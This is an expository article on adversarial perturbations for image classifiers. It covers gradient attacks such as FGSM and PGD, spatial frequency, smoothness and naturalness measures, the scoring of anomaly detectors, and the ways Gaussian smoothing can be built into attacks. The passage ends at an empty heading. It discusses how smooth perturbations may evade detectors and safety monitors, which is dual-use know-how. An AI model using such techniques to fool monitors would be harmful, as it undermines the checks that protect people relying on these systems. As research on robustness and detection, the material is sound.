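# Smooth Adversarial Perturbations and Whether Anomaly Detectors Catch Them

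## Adversarial perturbations, spatial frequency and detectors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained model err without changing what the input means to a person. Researchers have studied such changes for more than a decade, mostly on image classifiers. One defence is to add a detector, a separate procedure that scores each input as normal or suspicious, without changing the model. Many detectors rely on the fine grain that standard attacks tend to leave over an image. But an attacker can also make a smooth perturbation, which varies slowly across the image like a shadow. Whether a detector still catches it depends on what causes the grain and what the detector measures.

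### How a gradient attack works

A classifier that correctly labels a colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels on a side, receives the photograph as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. It outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is a number that grows as the probability of the right class shrinks. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to raise it.

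The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows the attacker how. It has one entry for each of the 150,528 numbers, and the entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number goes up. A large entry marks a place where a small change does a lot of damage, and its sign gives the direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

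$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. Every pixel value changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$, increasing where the gradient is positive and decreasing where it is negative. For GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 changed the predicted label of a photograph. This $\varepsilon$ is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

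Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small perturbations to the way many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change does. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.001 and an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255, the shift is about 2.4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and would typically move the output about 390 times less. The damage therefore comes from alignment with the gradient, and ordinary sensor noise of equal strength is nearly harmless.

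A deep network is only roughly linear, and its gradient changes as the image moves, so one big step is a crude attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any image that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. The attack usually starts from a random point in the set. For five test images Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has kept its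 place: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It isn't always cheap, since a strong run may need thousands of steps according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). And it needs access to the model's gradients, or to those of a similar model.

The allowed set is normally a ball around the original image, and its radius is the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

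$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses typical L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images, and 4/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the L-infinity norm is awkward to minimise directly because it depends only on the largest change. An attacker who has changed one value by the full budget can therefore change all the others by as much without increasing the norm. The L2 norm increases with every change. Changing all 150,528 values of the dog photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, the same as switching 37 of them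 from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone.

Neither norm changes when a perturbation's pixels are shuffled, so a budget alone does not limit how rough or smooth the perturbation can be. The choice of norm still affects smoothness indirectly, because it changes which perturbation the attack finds. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found that smoothness varies with the norm even when the attack does not optimize for it.

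### Spatial frequency

A norm doesn't describe how a perturbation is arranged across an image, so the arrangement is usually described by its spatial frequency, which is how quickly the pattern varies, in cycles per pixel. A checkerboard whose squares are single pixels goes from light to dark and back every two pixels along any row. Its frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel, the highest a pixel grid can hold. A soft shadow that darkens and lightens once across a 224-pixel photograph has a frequency of 1/224, or about 0.0045 cycles per pixel. Both patterns can stay within the same L-infinity budget.

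Any image is a sum of wave patterns like these, from slow to fast and at every orientation. The Fourier transform finds how much of each pattern the image contains. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write the sum with complex numbers. For a grey image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, the brightness at row $r$ and column $c$ can equally be written with cosines:

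$$x(r,c) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\,l} A(k,l)\,\cos\!\Big(2\pi\big(kr/H + lc/W\big) + \phi(k,l)\Big)$$

Each pair $(k,l)$ stands for one wave, with $k$ running from 0 to $H-1$ and $l$ from 0 to $W-1$. The magnitude $A(k,l)$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\phi(k,l)$ sets its position. The squared magnitude is the power at that frequency, and the power spectrum is the list of all these powers. In an example from *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), a picture of bare tree trunks has its power at low frequencies, and fine leaves would add power at high ones.

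Photographs of the world have similar spectra, with power falling off roughly as one over the square of the spatial frequency. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) credits this observation to the vision scientist David Field. The first reports date from 1987, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found the same slope in random patches of photographs. The slope varies between scenes, and *Nature in motion*, a study of human vision, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.6 for the exponent of the amplitude, which means 1.6 to 3.2 for the power. Power typically falls off more steeply in mammograms than in photographs, as *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) notes, so a rule for flagging too much fine detail that works on street scenes may not work on mammograms. The cause of the falloff is less settled. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats the explanation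 that scenes are collages of objects whose sizes follow a power law, while others have credited the way near objects hide far ones.

Under the inverse-square rule, every octave (a doubling of frequency) holds about the same total power, because it contains four times as many wave patterns as the octave below it, each with about a quarter of the power. A 224-pixel image has nearly seven octaves between 1 cycle per image and the limit of 112. More than half of the photograph's variation therefore lies below 14 cycles per image, in under 2% of the patterns. The top octave contains about three quarters of the patterns but only about a seventh of the power. A little added noise is harder to detect among a photograph's strong low frequencies than at the top of the spectrum, where the photograph's own patterns are much weaker.

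### Why the perturbations look like grain

The PGD update moves each value according to the sign of its own gradient entry, and under an L-infinity budget the projection clips each value separately. No term in the update links a pixel to its neighbours. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019), an early study of smooth perturbations, found that clipping each pixel separately to the valid brightness range spoiled the smoothness of its perturbations.

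This independence only makes roughness possible. If the gradient varied slowly across the image, its signs would form large patches of plus and minus, and the perturbation would be blotchy. The roughness has to come mainly from the gradient itself, and much of it comes from the architecture of these networks.

Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, and many of these filters move more than one pixel at a time to shrink the output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a uniform 16 by 16 image and a 2 by 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time, with three weights of +1 and one of −1. In every block of four pixels, three get a gradient of +1 and the fourth gets −1, so the gradient is a fine repeating texture even though the image is uniform. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, has a similar effect because the gradient flows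 back only to that value. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured a jump in high-frequency content at each max-pooling stage of a ResNet50, a common convolutional network. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so training can't be the whole cause.

Activation functions and filters also contribute. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a sharp kink. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) found that training networks with the kink rounded off made the input gradients smoother on all three image collections it compared. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) argues that networks built from small filters drift towards high-frequency features because a filter only a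 few pixels wide cannot be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. Vision transformers, which process an image in patches without those sliding filters, were still open to attack, but their perturbations had more energy at low frequencies.

The sign operation probably adds some high-frequency noise, since an entry close to zero, whose sign is nearly arbitrary, changes its pixel as much as the largest entry does. These explanations don't form a complete theory. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating images that excite chosen neurons, described the same high-frequency patterns and attributed an important part of them to pooling and skipped pixels, but said the full reason was unknown.

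Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 against eleven variants of a convolutional network and summed the perturbations' power in rings of equal frequency. In all eleven, power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest. Some of that rise occurs because the outer rings contain more patterns. White noise, in which every pixel is random and independent, would also give a rising curve, with about three quarters of its power in the top octave. The measurement therefore doesn't establish that the perturbations are more concentrated at high frequencies than white noise is. It does show that their spectrum is very unlike a photograph's, and that difference is enough for a detector to use.

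### Detectors, monitors and how to score them

A detector only produces a score for each input. It is one part of a safety monitor, which Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, define as a component that checks whether a system is violating specific safety properties and triggers corrective action. In a car, for example, the monitor might slow the vehicle when the detector's score crosses a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, since an unusual input can be harmless and an ordinary one can fool the model. They also warn that adversarial inputs are likely to get past monitors designed for general faults.

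Suppose a detector gives five clean images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and five attacked images the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the alarm threshold at 0.45, four of the five attacked images raise the alarm, a true positive rate of 80%. One of the five clean images does too, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but lets a second attack through, so the true positive rate drops to 60%.

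The AUC (the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. The ten images make 25 pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The attacked image scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25 = 0.88. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and a lower value means that the detector tends to score attacked inputs as more normal than clean ones.

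A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. On video at 30 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1% produces 18 false alarms a minute. Each AUC also describes a detector's performance against one particular attack. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on the Fourier magnitudes of CIFAR-10 images, with a separate classifier for each attack. The AUC was 0.979 against PGD but 0.561, barely above chance, against an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

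That second attack evaded detection because it was small. Smoothness offers another way to evade it, and Dabouei and colleagues pointed out that a smooth perturbation can also be larger, because people may mistake it for a natural shadow. Removing the fine noise doesn't necessarily make an attack much less successful. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that, on models that handle images and text together, PGD confined to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary PGD with the same budget. Would a detector that has learned to respond to fine noise catch a smooth perturbation?

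## What "smooth", "spatially coherent" and "natural" mean

Papers on this subject use "smooth" in different senses. Dabouei and colleagues mean a perturbation with little energy at high frequencies, where energy is the sum of the squared values. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for a perturbation that is smooth wherever the photograph is smooth but may be noisy on grass or sharp along an outline. A detector of fine noise could easily miss the first kind and catch the second.

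A perturbation is smooth if its energy lies mostly at low spatial frequencies, so that blurring hardly changes it. It is spatially coherent if its values at nearby points are strongly correlated, but it can still have sharp edges. It is natural if the perturbed image stays close to what the world or the sensor normally produces. Unlike the other two properties, naturalness also depends on the original image.

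A perturbation with one of these properties may or may not have the other two, except that a smooth perturbation is always coherent over short distances.

### Measuring smoothness and coherence

Dabouei and colleagues measure roughness by blurring the perturbation and taking the energy of whatever the blur removed:

$$\Omega(\delta; h) = \|\delta - \delta * h\|_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the blur's set of weights, and $\delta * h$ is the blurred copy, in which a weighted average of its neighbourhood replaces each value. The difference between the two is the residual. The same quantity has a second form in terms of waves. If the blur lets through a fraction $g(k,l)$ of the wave $(k,l)$, and $A(k,l)$ is that wave's strength in the perturbation, then

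$$\Omega(\delta; h) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\,l} A(k,l)^2\,\big(1 - g(k,l)\big)^2$$

A Gaussian blur barely changes slow waves, so they add almost nothing to the sum, while fast waves add nearly all their power. The two forms agree because of Parseval's theorem, by which an image's energy is the same whether we sum its squared pixel values or its suitably scaled squared wave strengths. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses the same theorem to compare everyday distortions such as motion blur and JPEG compression by frequency.

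Doubling a perturbation quadruples its raw roughness without changing its shape. Dividing the roughness by the perturbation's total energy gives a share, $\Omega(\delta;h)/\|\delta\|_2^2$, that does not depend on the perturbation's size and, for a Gaussian blur, lies between 0 and 1. The raw roughness measures how much fine detail the attack adds to the image, and the share describes the perturbation's shape.

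Raw roughness and its share of the total energy can both be computed by hand for a row of eight values. The row has four values of +1 followed by four of −1, with its ends joined into a ring, and the blur uses the weights ¼, ½, ¼. A value inside a run has neighbours equal to itself, so the blur doesn't change it. A +1 at the end of a run has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1, so it blurs to ½ + ¼ − ¼ = ½, leaving a residual of ½. Four of the eight values are at the end of a run, and each has a squared residual of ¼. The raw roughness is therefore 4 × ¼ = 1, the total energy is 8, and the share is 1/8.

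Coherence needs a different measure. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, used the covariance as a function of distance:

$$C(d) = \text{average of } \delta_i\,\delta_j \text{ over pairs of pixels } d \text{ apart}$$

They summarise it by the decay length, the distance over which $C$ falls to $1/e$ (about 37%) of its value. Dividing $C(d)$ by $C(0)$ gives a correlation. In the row above, six of the eight neighbouring pairs have the same sign and two have opposite signs, so the correlation between neighbours is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The table gives the same calculations for five signals, each with an L-infinity norm of 1.

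| Eight values in a ring | Energy | Raw roughness | Share | Correlation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One slow cosine wave | 4 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Four +1, then four −1 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| A single 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 alternating | 8 | 8 | 1 | −1 |

Three of these signals also have the same L2 norm, but their roughness ranges from zero to the maximum. The single spike contains every frequency in equal strength, so its share of 0.375 equals the average for white noise.

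In the table, correlation falls as the share rises because both are weighted averages over the same power spectrum. Smoothness makes a perturbation spatially coherent. If all of its energy lies below $f$ cycles per pixel, the correlation between pixels $d$ apart along a row is at least $\cos(2\pi f d)$, provided $fd$ is no more than one half. For $f = 0.02$, the correlation is at least 0.99 between neighbours and 0.81 at five pixels.

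Standard attacks produce neither. Roth and colleagues computed the covariance for three of them on CIFAR-10, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The correlations fell off much faster with distance than those of the photographs. They also built a noise attack with decay lengths of up to 16 pixels, half the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so attacks are not limited to short-range structure.

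### Four hard cases

A constant brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel. It changes only the zero-frequency component, and blurring the shift leaves it unchanged, so its roughness is exactly zero. Its correlation is 1 at every distance, at least when calculated from raw products, as Roth and colleagues do (subtracting the mean first would leave nothing to correlate). Whether the shift is natural depends on which colour channels it changes. Raising red, green and blue together looks like a slightly longer exposure, but raising green alone by the same amount, which also has zero roughness, gives a colour cast that a working camera would rarely produce.

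A sticker with flat colours and hard edges is coherent but not smooth, though how clearly this shows depends on its size. Suppose a square sticker shifts a plain background by a constant amount, and we blur this perturbation using a Gaussian with a sigma of 4 pixels. If the sticker is 8 pixels wide, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.88, yet about half of the energy is in the residual. If it is 50 pixels wide, only about 7% is. Judged by this share of energy alone, the large sticker would pass as smooth, even though the blur changes the pixels along its border by almost half of the sticker's contrast. The share is an average over the whole perturbation, so it can hide a few sharp edges.

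Noise confined to grass or fur can look natural even though it is rough by every measure above. Zhang and colleagues explain this by masking, and compare it to digital watermarking, where textured areas and contours can hide a strong signal but any change to a flat area leaves a visible flaw. Moving the same noise from grass to a clear sky would make it obvious without changing its roughness or decay length. To test their own perturbations, Zhang and colleagues devised a way to magnify whatever breaks the local smoothness of a single image. It exposed the patterns left by several popular attacks, while the perturbations in their own examples stayed virtually invisible.

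A cast shadow is natural and coherent, but it has an edge. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) used shadows to attack traffic-sign classifiers, with success rates of 98.23% and 90.47% on two standard test sets. In real-world trials, the shadows misled a moving camera more than 95% of the time. A shadow removes a fraction of the light, so it darkens bright areas more than dark ones. For example, a shadow that removes 40% lowers a white area from 0.9 to 0.54 but black lettering only from 0.1 to 0.06. The perturbation inside the shadow is therefore a faint negative of the sign, including the edges of its letters, which shows that a natural change can have fine detail without noise.

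### Measuring naturalness

No formula applied to $\delta$ alone can measure naturalness, so researchers usually ask people. For heart recordings, they ask clinicians. For driving scenes, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected naturalness ratings from 126 participants on a five-point scale. The 2,688 images came from a driving simulator and showed cars that were clean, ordinarily painted, or covered with one of five published attack patterns. The highest-rated attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for the clean cars.

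That gap is larger than the literature suggests. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of these, 20 stressed that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 included no experiment to check.

The naturalness ratings also depended on viewing conditions unrelated to the attack. Changing the distance, viewing angle or light improved the ratings by up to 34.73%. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from certain angles. A score from one viewpoint is therefore weak evidence about other viewpoints, and anyone who calls a perturbation natural should specify the scene and the viewers.

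### How the norm affects smoothness

To measure the norm's indirect effect on smoothness, Duhme and colleagues used the general norm

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

for values of $p$ from 1 to 2. At $p = 1$, changing one pixel by 1 costs as much as changing a hundred pixels by 0.01 each. At $p = 2$ the spread-out change costs only a tenth as much. A low $p$ therefore favours sparse perturbations, which concentrate on a few pixels, and an isolated change is rough, like the spike in the table. Duhme and colleagues looked for the $p$ that best reconciles sparsity with smoothness.

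They wrote that they knew of no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations, and proposed three. Two of them share a formula that is close in spirit to the 2019 roughness measure but covers a range of blurs instead of one:

$$T_C(\delta) = -\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,\big|C_\alpha(\delta) - \delta\big|\,d\alpha$$

$C_\alpha$ is a smoothing operation of strength $\alpha$. The first measure uses a Gaussian blur with sigma equal to $\alpha$, and the second uses a low-pass filter, which removes every wave above a cut-off frequency. The cut-off drops as $\alpha$ grows. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means greater smoothness, and the best possible score is zero. The study used whole-number strengths from 1 to 10. The exponential weights put about 63% of the total weight on $\alpha = 1$, so the Gaussian version mostly reflects detail that a one-pixel blur can remove.

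The third measure rests on the first-order Taylor approximation, which extends a signal from a point along its slope there. It predicts each value of the perturbation from a set $N(x)$ of neighbouring pixels and takes the size of the error:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \underset{a \in N(x)}{\text{mean}}\big[\delta(a) + \nabla\delta(a)\cdot(x - a)\big] \qquad\qquad T_\nabla(\delta) = -\|\hat\delta - \delta\|_2$$

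The prediction is exact on a steady ramp of any steepness, so a ramp gets the perfect score. A symmetric blur also leaves a ramp unchanged, except near its ends. All three measures respond to bends and jumps but are not affected by a constant slope, whereas total variation adds up every rise and fall, including the steady rise or fall of a ramp.

Duhme and colleagues tested five convolutional image classifiers (from the ResNet and VGG families) and four transformers (ViT and Swin) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flower photographs and German traffic signs. Each model had a normal version and an adversarially trained one, which was trained partly on attacked images. To make the attacks equally effective, they set the budget for every combination and every $p$ so that accuracy fell to a third of its usual value. They measured sparsity with two indices of how unevenly a total is distributed. After rescaling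 every measure to run from 0 to 1, they picked the $p$ whose worst score was highest.

Smoothness rose with $p$ and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3, although one might expect it to peak at 1, and fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. Duhme and colleagues attribute the position of the peak mainly to their use of a different attack algorithm at exactly $p = 1$, so it may not be an effect of the norm. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was a $p$ of about 1.3 to 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered tightly around 1.3. Those for transformers were mostly 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more, and for one Swin model the best value moved from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training.

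The rise in smoothness may also partly reflect the size of the perturbations, because none of the three measures divides by the perturbation's energy. Among equally effective attacks on a roughly linear model, the one designed for $p = 2$ needs the least energy, almost by definition. Attacks with a lower $p$ would then score as rougher partly because they are bigger. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 does not remove this effect. Repeating the analysis with each score divided by the perturbation's energy would show how much of the trend comes from shape. The range of $p$ also stops at 2, so the results don't directly cover the L-infinity norm, which most PGD attacks use.

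### Why smooth does not mean invisible

It is tempting to assume that a smooth perturbation is harder to see than a grainy one of equal size. Often it is easier.

How well the eye can see a pattern depends on its frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, which is cycles per pixel times pixels per degree. Vision researchers measure contrast sensitivity by finding the faintest striped pattern that people can detect on a uniform background. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits one model to data from 18 such studies. For steady patterns of light and dark, sensitivity is highest at intermediate frequencies and falls at lower and higher ones. For patterns that differ only in colour, sensitivity stays high down to the lowest frequencies. Making a colour cast more gradual across an image therefore doesn't hide it the way it hides a change in brightness.

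In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) used an older model of this kind to limit perturbations frequency by frequency. They split images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, described each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and calculated how strong each pattern could be for a viewer 60 centimetres from an ordinary screen. The limits ranged from 6.3, for patterns at about 0.2 cycles per pixel, to 68.8, for the finest pattern. Because each pattern has the same energy at the same strength, these limits are L2 norms, and the finest pattern can be changed about eleven times as much as the most visible one. Deng and Karam add that people easily notice the low-frequency perturbations of earlier attacks even when the norm is small.

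Visibility drops again at the lowest frequencies in Deng and Karam's table. The limit rises to 24.5 for the widest stripes that fit in a block and to 34.6 for a uniform shift of the block, though the underlying model does not cover a uniform shift and Deng and Karam estimated that value from the neighbouring ones. At their viewing distance, a degree spans about 33 pixels, and sensitivity peaks near 6.5 cycles per degree. Blotches that repeat every five pixels fall at that peak, while a soft shadow as wide as a 224-pixel photograph has only about 0.15 cycles per degree. So lightly blurring a perturbation and then scaling it back up to its old energy can make it easier to see, while a much heavier blur may hide it again. Moving closer to the screen changes which patterns are most visible, because each pattern then covers a larger angle.

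These thresholds come from plain backgrounds, and a photograph's own texture can mask a change. There is less evidence from real images. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) restricted its attacks to middle and high frequencies because low-frequency changes were perceptible. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) penalised low-frequency changes to photographs of faces, which cut the low-frequency share of the perturbation from 60% to 49%. The paper attributes its better-looking results to this reduction, but the penalty also more than halved the perturbation's total size, which would have improved the pictures anyway.

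*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison from a small user study, in which eight people saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, compared with 19.0% of the images with a smooth, coherent perturbation, and 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two attacks that work directly on pixels. Smoothness did little or nothing to hide the changes in this study, but the perturbations were not equal in size. The smooth attack had a nominal budget of 16/255, but it penalised larger changes rather than forbidding them. Its reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, was about 22 decibels, which implies a typical change of about 20/255.

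Their question also measured suspicion more than visibility, because participants never saw the original for comparison. For example, a shadow on a road sign is easy to see, but few people would call the photograph modified. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports 330 people's answers to a similar question, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Varying the budget suits a study of the effect of size. Isolating the effect of smoothness would take the same kind of survey with the energy held fixed and only the frequency varied.

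## How Gaussian smoothing changes a perturbation

The weights in a Gaussian blur follow a bell curve of width sigma, and sigma alone determines which patterns survive. An attack can apply the blur at any of several points in its calculation, with quite different results. Blurring a finished perturbation often removes most of its effect, while an attack that accounts for the blur from the start can fool a network on nearly every image.

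### What the blur does to a wave

Take a row of pixels whose values follow the wave $\cos(2\pi f x)$. The blurred value at $x$ is the average of the wave at $x-u$, where the displacement $u$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard identity splits the shifted wave in two:

$$\cos\big(2\pi f(x-u)\big) = \cos(2\pi f x)\cos(2\pi f u) + \sin(2\pi f x)\sin(2\pi f u)$$

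The sine term averages to zero, because $u$ is negative as often as it is positive. What remains is the original wave times a constant $g(f)$, the average of $\cos(2\pi f u)$. Differentiating $g$ with respect to $f$ and integrating by parts gives an equation with a simple solution:

$$g'(f) = -4\pi^2\sigma^2 f\, g(f), \quad g(0) = 1 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad g(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The blur multiplies a wave's amplitude by a factor that falls very fast as the frequency rises, and leaves the wave's position and frequency unchanged. On an image, the same formula holds for waves at any orientation. For white noise, each blurred value is a weighted sum of independent random values, so its variance is the original variance times the sum of the squared weights, which is about $1/(4\pi\sigma^2)$.

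| What remains after the blur | σ = 1 pixel | σ = 2 pixels | σ = 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, 4-pixel period | 29% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Amplitude, 8-pixel period | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| Amplitude, 16-pixel period | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| Amplitude, 32-pixel period | 98% | 93% | 73% |
| Variance of white noise | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |

The fraction of a wave's amplitude that survives smoothing depends only on the product $\sigma f$, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the frequency at which a given loss occurs. A wave loses half its amplitude when its period is about 5.3 times $\sigma$.

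### Where the blur can enter

The simplest way to make a smooth perturbation is to run an ordinary attack and blur the result. In the earlier linear model, a perturbation aligned with the weights moved the output by 2.4. If the signs of those weights are random from pixel to pixel, a blur with a sigma of 2 leaves $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$, or 4%, of that shift, which is about 0.1. The perturbation's L2 norm falls less, to 14% of its old value. Scaling the blurred perturbation back up to its old norm therefore recovers only 28% of the original effect.

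Smoothing a perturbation after generating it doesn't always ruin the attack. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) tested this on heart traces and compared it with building the smoothing into the attack. On the model under attack, smoothing afterwards had a success rate of 80.3%, against 82.5% with smoothing built in. The gap was much larger on a second network (16.6% against 58.1%), while on a third, smoothing afterwards did slightly better.

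An attacker can instead optimise a hidden variable $z$ and add its blurred copy, $\delta = g * z$, to the image. Each step then evaluates the smooth perturbation itself, so the attack does not rely on detail that the blur would remove. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is the gradient with respect to $\delta$, blurred. A plain gradient step in $z$ therefore moves $\delta$ along a gradient that has been blurred twice, which is equivalent to one blur with a sigma about 1.4 times as large. *TESSER* (2025) describes a variant that blurs the photograph and the perturbation together before passing them to the model at each step, so the photograph loses fine detail too.

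Smoothing the gradient leaves the image alone and blurs only the direction of each step. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, arrived at this from another direction. They wanted a perturbation that would still work if the image moved by a few pixels, so they set out to raise the average loss over many shifted copies. If $T_s$ shifts an image by $s$ and $w_s$ is the weight of that shift, the gradient of the average loss is

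$$\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\big[\nabla L(T_s x)\big] \;\approx\; \sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\big[\nabla L(x)\big] \;=\; W * \nabla L(x)$$

With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, the attack would have to compute 225 gradients per step to get the exact sum. It instead approximates the sum by computing one gradient and blurring it with the kernel $W$, whose entries are the weights.

Dong and colleagues justify the approximation by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, and this part of the argument looks weak. If the loss were perfectly invariant, the gradient would move with the picture. Shifting each gradient back would then give the same array, and averaging would produce no blur. The approximation instead requires the gradient to stay fixed while the picture moves. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss hardly changes under shifts of up to ten pixels, but that is little evidence of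 how the gradient behaves. It seems safer to treat the method as a blur of the gradient and judge it by its results.

In those results, Dong and colleagues' strongest attack from a single source model succeeded against eight defended models about 30% of the time with a uniform kernel, 40% with one whose weights fall off linearly, and 41% with a Gaussian. They conclude that larger shifts should get lower weights. Lower weights may also help because of how the kernel scales each wave. A uniform blur 15 pixels wide multiplies a wave with a 10-pixel period by −0.22, so the attack moves that wave in the wrong direction. A full Gaussian multiplies every wave by a positive number, so a small step along the blurred gradient still raises the loss.

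Other filters can also weaken fine patterns. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, multiplies each wave in the gradient by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ runs from 0 for a constant to 1 for the finest pattern and $p$ sets the filter's strength.

The remaining option is to penalise roughness, by subtracting a multiple of $\Omega(\delta; h)$ from the quantity that the attack maximises. Duhme and colleagues distinguish this kind of attack from those that restrict the search to smooth perturbations. A penalty lets the attack keep some fine detail where the gain in loss is worth the price. For a linear model with gradient $w$, we can solve the problem exactly. Maximising

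$$w\cdot\delta - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Omega(\delta;h)$$

gives a perturbation in which each wave has the strength it had in $w$, divided by $\mu + \lambda(1-g)^2$. The penalty is thus a filter as well, but a soft one. With $\lambda = 99\mu$, the finest waves keep 1% of the strength they would have had without the penalty, and no increase in $\lambda$ brings them quite to zero. A recent use is *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), an attack on the recognition of objects in aerial and satellite images, which adds a smoothing term to its loss to hold back high-frequency noise.

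### Why the order of operations matters

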